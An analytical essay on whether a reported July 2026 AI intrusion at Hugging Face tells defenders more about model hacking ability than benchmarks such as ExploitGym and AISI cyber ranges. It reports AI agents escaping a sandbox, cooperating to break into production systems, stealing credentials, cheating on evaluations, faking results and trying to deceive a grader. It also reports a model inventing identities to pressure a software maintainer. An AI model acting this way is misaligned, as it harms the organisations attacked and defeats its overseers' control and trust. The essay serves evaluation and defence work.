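# Real-world incidents as evidence of what current AI models can do

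## What is the claim, and what do capability tests measure?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write and run code, and some can now use that skill to break into computer systems. Much of what the public knows about this ability comes from tests in which developers, universities and government institutes give models hacking problems under controlled conditions and publish the scores. Real incidents are the other source. In July 2026, models that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. People who defend networks have to decide whether such an event should change their view of current models more than a test score would.

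OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, while it was still investigating. OpenAI (2026) said it did so partly because early findings would "help calibrate on what models are now capable of", and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted the line the same day. Calibrating here means bringing an estimate into line with the evidence. This is the weak form of the claim that incidents are informative, namely that an intrusion is one piece of evidence among several and that people who consider it will estimate capabilities better than people who ignore it. It is hard to see how this could be false.

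The strong form of the claim is that a concrete intrusion informs defenders more than a capability report (a published account of what a model achieved in tests). It is an argument to be tested and isn't attributed to anyone in particular, though some statements come near it. OpenAI went beyond calibration when it wrote that British tests had shown models sustaining long attacks, and that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) told readers who suspected a marketing stunt that the break-in was "a perfect example" of a conclusion that *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) had reached in May, that AI agents can develop working attacks on their own. But an example that supports a paper's conclusion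 may add little to it, and a reader of Willison could as easily credit the test, which was published two months before the intrusion. Settling the comparison requires knowing what the capability reports contained and what they measured.

### Capability, propensity and the parts of an agent

Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, whether or not it usually does it. Propensity is how likely the model is to do it in given conditions. A case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, illustrates the difference. In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking evaluation of 122 runs with open internet access. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software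 project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, but one such run is enough to establish that a model can attempt this.

The propensity differs by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 produced nine of the ten bad runs in 43 attempts, a rate of about 21 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other in 35 attempts, or 3 per cent. Both rates come from a single evaluation in which some prompts wrongly led the model to believe that no legitimate solution existed, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

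AISI's document is an incident report, meaning a published account by the victim, the developer or an investigator of something that happened on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a capability report. Irregular, a firm that tests models with their developers, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges against real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no success against fully hardened targets. The distinction between the two kinds of document is not always clear, since both the AISI incident and the July intrusion began as tests.

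A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop with tools, so that it can issue a command, read the result and choose the next command, thousands of times if the budget allows. This software, called the harness, gives the model instructions, tools and some form of memory. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses that programmers use every day. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a better harness can raise the score without any change to the model.

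Safeguards are the measures meant to stop a deployed model from causing harm: training that makes it refuse, classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous requests and actions), and monitoring. People who test for capability usually switch off whatever safeguards they can. With the filters off, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the tasks that Wang and colleagues set it. With OpenAI's default filters on and ordinary prompting, it solved none. The filters stopped 88.2 per cent of those runs before the model used any tools, and in the rest it got no further than initial exploration. The models in the July intrusion also ran without the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's public products, as OpenAI confirmed in its later technical report. The unfiltered test and the incident therefore both describe models in a condition that an ordinary customer does not get.

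### ExploitGym

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. ExploitGym is a good one to examine because OpenAI's models were being tested on it when they broke into Hugging Face.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and if no one attacks it, it may do nothing worse than crash the program occasionally. An exploit is a method of using the flaw to make the program serve the attacker. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit has remained difficult for human specialists through decades of research. Wang and colleagues, who come from four academic institutions and from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, built 898 exploitation tasks from flaws in real software. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 (the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers), and 193 involve the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system).

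For each task, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so the benchmark is not designed to measure whether the agent can find flaws. The target holds a flag, a secret string that the agent can read only after gaining the ability to run code with privileges it should not have. Scoring depends on whether the agent captures the flag and whether it used the assigned flaw rather than an unrelated shortcut, which a second AI agent judges from the record of the run. Two of the authors checked two AI judges against their own verdicts on 58 runs. One judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

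In the May 2026 results, each model had one two-hour attempt at each task, against software with its standard defences turned off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. The other four models each solved between 4 and 15. The models differed most on kernel tasks, where GPT-5.5 solved 22, Mythos Preview solved 12 and no other model solved more than one.

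Those figures are now out of date. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI reported 33.7 per cent on ExploitGym for GPT-5.6, which would be about 303 tasks, or nearly twice the best result in May. The two results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI let its model run for longer. The scoring may also differ. METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI admitted to its offices after the intrusion, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym left out the judging step. If OpenAI calculated its published score the same way, 33.7 per cent counts every captured flag, by whatever route, and should be compared with Mythos Preview's 226 flags in May rather than 157.

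### How far the counting rule moves the score

The model succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, or 17 per cent, but some of the tasks have no solution of the intended kind. A flaw can crash a program without giving an attacker any control over it, and specialists often cannot tell in advance which flaws are like that. METR cites the benchmark team's estimate that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to exploit through the assigned flaw. That would leave between 539 and 629 solvable tasks, and 157 is 25 to 29 per cent of that number.

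The correction raises every model in the same proportion, so the ranking stays as it was. What changes is the ceiling. A model that scored somewhere between 60 and 70 per cent would have solved everything there was to solve, and a reader who took 100 per cent as the maximum would think it still had a third of the way to go. The estimate itself is soft. Wang and colleagues do not have a reference exploit for every task, and a flaw that looks useless in 2026 may only be waiting for a better attacker. (The unsolvable tasks also had a part in the July intrusion, since METR found that agents stuck on them went looking for ways to cheat.)

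Other choices move the number just as far. Here is the May result of Claude Mythos Preview, counted in four ways from the figures of Wang and colleagues and the estimate that METR relays:

| What counts as a solve | Tasks in the count | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned flaw, standard defences on | 898 | 45 | 5% |
| Assigned flaw, defences off (the published score) | 898 | 157 | 17% |
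| Any flaw, defences off | 898 | 226 | 25% |
| Assigned flaw, defences off, solvable tasks only | 539–629 | 157 | 25–29% |

Which row matters depends on the reader's purpose. For a defender whose software has its protections on, as most software does, the 5 per cent figure is the most relevant. An intruder can use any flaw, so "any flaw" is the better rule for picturing an attack. Under that rule, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, compared with published scores of 157 and 120, so the gap between the two leading models narrows from 37 flags to 16. In 90 of its runs, GPT-5.5 captured the flag through a flaw other than the assigned one. The official score excludes those runs, which makes sense for a controlled comparison, but they are the part of the data that most resembles what happened in July, when models that lacked a legitimate route found another.

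Several features of the test also hold the score below what the models could do. Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36 per cent. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks with no clear levelling off, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost all its gains in the first half hour. No model had a second attempt or specialised tools. Some failures reflected a model's propensity to refuse or stop early rather than a lack of skill, so the score does not measure capability alone. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times on safety grounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unusable. That judgement must have been right on about a third of the tasks, but it received no credit.

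A benchmark can also mislead by being too easy. The research group Epoch AI points out that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, which hid a real gap in their ability to write exploits. ExploitGym helped reveal that gap. Difficulty labels can mislead too. Irregular sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy ones, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges (39 per cent) than on medium ones (30 per cent). The labels do carry some information, since neither model solved any challenge in the top category. Below that level, how hard specialists expect a challenge to be seems to differ from how hard it is for a model.

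### Hazard, frequency and consequence

Even if the score were perfect, it would describe only the model, and a defender wants to know about attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), of the network company Cisco, made this objection in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They start from standard risk assessment in engineering, which involves identifying a hazard, working out how often it will occur, and working out how bad the result will be. Designing a cyber benchmark identifies a hazard, and running a model on it partly addresses frequency, because attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works reliably. Frequency also depends on factors outside the model: whether the tool makes attacks cheaper, lets one operator hit many victims at once, lets untrained people carry them out, or gets past existing defences. How bad the result will be depends on still other factors,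 such as who the attackers are and whether the tool allows a kind of attack that was impossible before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up money or passwords. Researchers had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails, and most of the conditions for adoption seemed to hold. But the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and an industry group recorded a sudden fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. The difficulty of writing emails was probably never what limited phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's older suggestion that scammers make their emails clumsy on purpose, to filter out everybody except the most gullible, in which case the studies of fluent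 phishing had measured the wrong skill.

The paper is from January 2025, and its evidence has aged because its examples concern models that answered questions or drafted text, not models that carry out whole attacks. Its division into hazard, frequency and consequence still holds, and it applies to incidents as much as to tests. The July intrusion had a real victim, so it provides some evidence about consequence, which ExploitGym cannot. It provides almost no evidence about adoption by attackers, because no attacker chose to launch it.

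### Cyber ranges

Benchmarks differ from real attacks partly in how their tasks are structured. ExploitGym presents one flaw at a time, while an intruder has to find a way in, look around, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and recover from mistakes. A cyber range tests this longer sequence by having a model attempt a complete attack on a simulated computer network.

AISI has built several ranges. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and a successful attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Because the tasks consist of steps, AISI can record partial progress, which ExploitGym's all-or-nothing rule does not allow. The institute's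 paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that progress rose with the logarithm of the computation used during the run. For example, each tenfold increase in computation added about the same number of steps, and AISI saw no point at which this stopped. A range score therefore depends on how much computation the model was allowed, and an attacker who can use more should expect a higher score.

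Models progressed quickly on these ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. But the ranges were easy targets. They contained planted weaknesses, and the model began with a foothold inside the network. As late as July, AISI noted that the network had no one defending it and no defensive software, and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

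The latest range addresses some of this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, designed in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model AISI ran for comparison, never solved it. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computation, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

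A count of 12 out of 12 gives information about the model's success rate that a single event cannot. If the true rate on Zero Energy were below 78 per cent, the model would succeed twelve times in a row less than one time in twenty, so the rate is very probably higher than that. The price is also useful because Lukošiūtė and Swanda say cost is among the outside factors that decide whether attackers take up a tool. The NCSC acted on the result without waiting for a victim. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That is some evidence against the strong form of the claim, at least where the test is a good one.

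Zero Energy still doesn't fully reproduce the conditions of an attack on a real company's network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and Thesis9 notes that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The largest unknown is how much the lack of defenders matters, because human intruders spend much of their effort avoiding detection, and the models didn't need to.

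GPT-5.6 Sol could not get through Zero Energy alone, but it took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a successful intrusion into a real network with different weaknesses. By METR's count, about 5 per cent of the agents in that attack were instances of Sol, and nearly all the others were instances of a research prototype that OpenAI describes as more capable. The two results do not contradict each other, but the range score alone is not enough to conclude that Sol poses no danger to a well-run company.

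## What happened in July 2026, and how firmly is each part known?

Three organisations have published first-hand accounts of the July intrusion, based on different material. Hugging Face had its own server logs and logs its staff recovered from an outside machine that the attackers had used as a base. OpenAI had the records of its test environment and its models' transcripts. METR, whose team included a researcher from Redwood Research, analysed about 1,300 of those transcripts and a copy of the messages that the agents had sent one another. Some parts of the story appear in two of these bodies of evidence and are unlikely to be badly wrong, while other parts come from only one organisation.

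### The weeks before

OpenAI runs its hacking tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection but could reach an internal package server, from which programs download the software they need. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says agents misused this server from May onwards. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through the server. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time.

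On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server. A security alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the route to administrator rights and switched to a fresh copy, which also wiped the messages. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

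Almost all of this relies on OpenAI's account, since METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July. The account reflects badly on the company, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with OpenAI having missed or failed to act on several signs. A company is unlikely to invent a story like that about itself, but it could still have left things out.

### 8 to 13 July

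On 8 July, agents working on ExploitGym reached the internet again, through a flaw in the package server that its vendor, JFrog, did not know about. This is one of the few steps that a fourth party has backed up. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that JFrog's release notes listed eight separate flaws and credited OpenAI with finding them. The first outside page the agents opened was a public bug tracker for an open-source project. That evening, an agent stuck on its task found a new way to leave messages on the server and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there.

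The agents next needed a base outside OpenAI. They found one in a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was using to run CyberGym, a benchmark closely related to ExploitGym. The customer's application required no login. The first action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the first recovered command with full control of the sandbox at 04:01. METR, working from the agents' transcripts, also places the takeover on the morning of 9 July. According to OpenAI, Modal has confirmed that the attack did not compromise Modal's platform.

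On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed on the public internet, and it posted them to the message board. METR mentions two working sets, while OpenAI mentions fourteen. Neither explains the difference, but they may simply have stopped counting at different times.

The break-in itself happened on Saturday, 11 July. At about 04:40 UTC, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's data-processing servers to return private files, including credentials for the production systems. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on one of these servers. METR puts this at about 16:00 UTC, whereas OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent's note that gives the time as 17:24. The difference probably doesn't matter, because METR had to reconstruct its times and the note gives no time zone.

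METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them took part that day. OpenAI says the agents went from running commands on a single server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one) in less than 13 hours.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process terminated them but doesn't know which one. That evening one of the remaining agents downloaded a 731-megabyte benchmark file from a user's private account. On 13 July agents altered a private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never went through. The last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC that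 day, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Hugging Face cut the attackers off, as it reported, but by then most of them had been gone for a day and a half. Read alone, its account suggests that the defence did more to end the attack than METR's evidence supports.

### How OpenAI learned that its models were responsible

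Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's own agents were attacking the company's internal network, where a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Nothing in the alert indicated a connection to Hugging Face.

The link between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this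 his favourite detail of the affair. OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July.

The attribution is among the most firmly established facts about the incident. Two companies collected evidence separately, on different networks, and found the same credentials, server name and storage account. The party that accepted responsibility also had the most to lose by doing so.

### The scale

The most often quoted figure, about 17,600 actions, comes from Hugging Face. The company reported "more than 17,000 recorded events" on 16 July and refined the number on 27 July in a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The animated replay that accompanies that account gives the exact total as 17,613, in about 6,280 clusters of related actions.

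The total is precise but incomplete, because it counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover from one sandbox. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the summary of the technical account, in which Hugging Face explains how it got the number. While fighting off the intrusion, its staff retrieved logs from the sandbox that the agents were using as a base. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and Hugging Face deciphered most of it with the help of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It then compared the result with its own platform's logs. The total leaves out what the agents did inside OpenAI's network, and it cannot show how many agents there were.

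According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. To check how complete its transcripts were, METR drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this it estimates that the agents in its collection produced well over 95 per cent of the board's traffic, and that its transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did there. All the underlying data came from OpenAI.

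The two sets of figures allow one rough cross-check. Hugging Face's count of actions jumps on 11 July, the third day of the intrusion, and METR found that message board traffic peaked the same day. Hugging Face had no access to the board when it published its count, and METR's message counts did not depend on Hugging Face's logs, so the agreement supports both.

### What the agents took and what they left alone

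OpenAI gives the fuller list of the damage. The agents ran commands on 41 production servers that process datasets, and gained full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud accounts, databases and Hugging Face's private network. They had administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and started their own privileged program in another. OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ slightly on Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. The technical report lists it among the services the agents accessed, while the shorter summary mentions only that they obtained credentials for it.

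Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the small applications that users host on the site). The company had also checked its published software packages and found them clean, but it did not yet know whether the agents had read any customer data. By 27 July it had found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, and had read some operational records of search queries. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

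Hugging Face is almost the only source for these assurances. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the compromise from METR's investigation, and METR relied on the two companies' timelines for the technical details of the attack. Showing that something did not happen also requires better records than showing that it did, because one gap in the logs could hide an exception. OpenAI's account supports Hugging Face's on one point, since it describes the agents proposing only one change to Hugging Face's source code, which was neither merged nor released.

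OpenAI also reports that the agents moved private data out of Hugging Face by placing it in public repositories on the same site. One agent encrypted a 16-megabyte benchmark archive and uploaded it in five parts. Another copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one, and OpenAI doesn't mention encryption in that case. The summary of Hugging Face's technical account mentions datasets that the attackers used as drop points, but not private rows being publicly visible.

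In a 28 July update, OpenAI reported that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials that were already public. The models used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI has not named most of these services, so outsiders cannot check its account with them. OpenAI is also the only source on the damage to its own systems. It says the agents had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July, and it reports no effect on its customers' data.

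### How the account changed

The basic claim made on 16 July, that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's production systems, has not needed correction, though most of the explanation has.

| Account | Which models | Purpose of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Unknown: a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one | None given |
| OpenAI, 21 July | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" | To obtain test solutions |
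| Hugging Face's summary, 27 July | An agent in an OpenAI evaluation | To steal test solutions, "as far as we were able to infer" |
| OpenAI, 28 July | The pre-release model was a research prototype, never meant for release | No change |
| METR, 26 August | About 95% of agents the prototype, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Mainly the prototype | Looking up solutions, and passing the grader |

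Hugging Face had good reason to think that the attacker was using either a jailbroken model, which is one that a user has tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight model without restrictions. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' filters blocked them, so it was natural to assume that the attacker had found a way round such filters. Hugging Face did not consider that a developer might be running its own models with the filters off, but it came close when it remarked that the attacker's software seemed to derive from a harness for security research.

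OpenAI's first description correctly identified the models involved but was misleading about how much each had contributed. On 21 July, it said that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, had been involved alongside a model that sounded like the next product. A week later, OpenAI explained that the second model had never been a candidate for release. By August, OpenAI was describing that model as a prototype of about the same size as Sol, trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and said it had carried out the main attack. METR's figure of 5 per cent would mean that Sol accounted for about 35 of the roughly 700 attackers.

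One of those few Sol agents repeated an attack that the prototype had already worked out and ran code on another production server, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to reach further into the cluster. Another used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. A Sol agent also put the private rows into a public dataset. On this evidence, Sol could follow a route that other agents had found and shared, which is less than many people would have inferred from seeing its name first in the announcement.

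The reported number of attackers also changed. On 16 July, Hugging Face described a "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes, but its technical account refers only to "the agent". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first disclosed the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face could not have seen the board in its own logs because it was inside OpenAI's network. The correction matters for judging capability because one agent breaking into a company alone would demonstrate a different ability from 700 agents pooling their discoveries. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

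OpenAI also revised its account of how the models got out of its network. On 21 July it described them moving from machine to machine inside its research environment until they reached one with internet access. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that the agents got out through the package server, and that their attacks on its internal machines were separate and did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. It had also written in July that its security team discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI learned of the link to Hugging Face only by talking to the company.

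Hugging Face made smaller corrections to its own account. It settled the question of customer data and changed its description of how the attackers got in. On 16 July, it described both flaws they used as ways to run code. In the 27 July version, it said that one flaw only exposed files and the other allowed code to run, which matches OpenAI's report.

### Why the motive took longest

According to every July account that gave a motive, the models broke in to steal answers. METR came to a different view because it could read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret flag for any task without exploiting anything, so they could have stopped there if they had only wanted answers. But many were stuck on unsolvable tasks and, having read the ExploitGym paper, expected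 its AI judge to reject flags obtained that way. They looked for a way to deceive the judge, and some reasoned that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face might show how it worked. OpenAI's version had no judge, so the calculated flags would have passed.

Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this from its logs, because an agent looking for answers and an agent studying the scorer would open the same benchmark datasets. Only the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI had, distinguishes the two.

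The two reports of 26 August still differ in emphasis. OpenAI's summary calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. But it also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because they were still reasoning about the grader, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Most likely, agents with tasks they could not solve began by searching for solutions and then, once they had the flags, needed a way to get them accepted. METR's explanation fits the evidence better for the days of the break-in itself.

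This finding is still less certain than the break-in. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR gave most of the work to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. At least 96 of the transcripts also contain results that the agents had faked while testing ways to mislead the scorer. Every case METR found was small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

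The reports of 26 August came 41 days after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. Defenders could learn from the announcement that AI agents were able to get into a technology company's production systems. They could not find out until late August which model had done most of the work, how many copies of it were cooperating, or what those copies were trying to do, and most of the guesses available before then were wrong.

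## Why might an intrusion be better evidence than a test score?

Even with so much unknown until late August, there is a case for ranking the July intrusion above a benchmark score. It has five steps:

1. What has happened is possible, so an intrusion is an existence proof (a single case that shows something can be done).
2. Nobody designed the target to be solvable or measurable.
3. All the stages of the attack had to work together, against live defences.
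4. The victim holds its own records and has no interest in flattering the model.
5. The developer admitted something that damaged it.

OpenAI inferred from the incident that the "theoretical capabilities" in AISI's tests applied to real systems. The word "theoretical" understates those tests, in which models ran real commands on real software. But AISI's ranges had no monitoring or staff, so the tests left open whether the skill would carry over to a network that people had built for work and that had both. The incident supplies a result from such a network.

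The agents in July also had to find the flaws themselves, which ExploitGym does not test. OpenAI stressed that they did this without access to source code, but that may be slightly overstated, because some of the software they attacked is open source.

The weak point in OpenAI's inference is that nearly all the agents in the break-in ran on the research prototype, while AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The July announcement identified Sol as both the model AISI tested and a model in the break-in, so the incident looked like a real-world check of the test result. The incident is good evidence that skills like those tested on a range can work on a real network, but much weaker evidence that Sol's skills do.

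### What an existence proof can refute

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos wrote in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* that the breach "closes one debate" by showing that AI can hack. One case is enough to support that conclusion. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, defends learning from single cases with the philosopher Karl Popper's example that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Likewise, the breach refutes the claim that no AI system could break into a company without a human directing it.

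Sarmiento, Whelan and Sprenger (2018), in *Case Studies and Popperian Falsification*, accept Flyvbjerg's point but add that a single observation can refute a proposition only if the proposition is meant to hold in every case. The July intrusion therefore doesn't refute "current models usually fail against live networks" or "few attackers could afford this." Most of the beliefs behind a security budget are statistical claims like these.

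An argument over OpenAI's safety policy shows how easily people move from a claim about one incident to a claim about a model's general capability. Under the policy, a model is a "critical" cyber risk if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) in many hardened, critical systems without human help, and OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts thought the incident met this definition, and its author, Casey Newton, was inclined to agree. But the definition requires "many" systems, so a break-in at one company, even with an escape through another vendor's software on the way, is a good reason to test for this capability but cannot establish it.

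Tests can also prove that something is possible. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Sol had found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. Whether an incident is better evidence than a test therefore depends on what each has shown to be possible. Irregular also found that Sol had clear limitations against hardened targets, in orchestration (running the parts of an operation together) and in operational security (not giving itself away), and that it did worse on tasks that required coherent work over a long period. A reader of that assessment would not have expected the July agents to keep a coordinated operation going for days, as they did. But there were hundreds of them, and most ran a different model, so the assessment of Sol may still be right.

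### A target that nobody built for a test

Test writers need tasks that can be solved and marked, and both requirements distort the result. ExploitGym, for example, contains some tasks that can't be solved. Marking has also become a problem because recent models cheat.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Sol tried to cheat on so many tasks that the answer depended on what METR did with those attempts:

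| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An intrusion does not have this problem. If the agents hold working credentials for a company's production systems, they have them however they got them, and no test rule can disqualify the result. Fortune (2026) noted that Sol, the model METR had been unable to measure, was one of the two involved in the attack. The behaviour that made Sol's test results so hard to interpret is a way for an intruder to gain access.

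The target was not necessarily typical of company networks. In *The first known runaway AI agent*, the software developer Martin Alderson pointed out that Hugging Face has an enormous attack surface, meaning the places where an outsider can try to get in. Its business is to accept and process models, datasets and code from strangers, and few banks or hospitals do anything comparable. Alderson was similarly unimpressed by the escape from OpenAI's sandbox. Companies install package servers to control which software their engineers use, but many of these servers will fetch from arbitrary websites if configured to. He saw a flaw in one as a sign of "a tool being considered more secure than it is" more than of a breakthrough by the model.

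OpenAI wrote in August that the agents had successfully attacked "hardened production environments". Alderson grants that Hugging Face has invested in its defences, which fits OpenAI's description, but neither account includes a measurement of those defences. A designed target has the advantage here, because AISI can state what protections a range has, give the same range to the next model and compare the models' results. Nobody can do this with Hugging Face, which closed the flaws and rebuilt the machines.

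### Whole attacks and live defences

A model may be good at every stage of an intrusion and still fail to complete it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has six stages and a model succeeds at each one 80 per cent of the time. If the stages are independent and the model gets one try at each, it completes the attack about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶). With a second try at each stage, its success rate per stage rises to 96 per cent and its rate for the whole attack to about 78 per cent. A benchmark of separate tasks can measure the 80 per cent but not the number of tries a real network would allow before somebody noticed, which affects the result at least as much.

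A completed intrusion shows that, in one case, all the stages of an attack worked together and the attackers got enough tries. Cyber ranges come closer to a real intrusion than benchmarks of single flaws do, but nobody defends their networks, so the July intrusion should be most valuable as evidence about attacks on defended networks.

The intrusion provides less evidence about how agents perform against live defences than that phrase suggests. Hugging Face had monitoring, and software based on language models flagged the compromise by connecting separate warning signs. But the main break-in happened on a Saturday, and Hugging Face's list of repairs afterwards included a better alerting system, so that a serious signal would reach a member of staff within minutes "any day of the week". This suggests that the response that weekend was slower than the company wanted. Most of the agents had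 also stopped before the security team cut them off. During the critical hours, the defences could record the agents but did not yet stop them, so the conditions were closer to those of a cyber range than they first appear.

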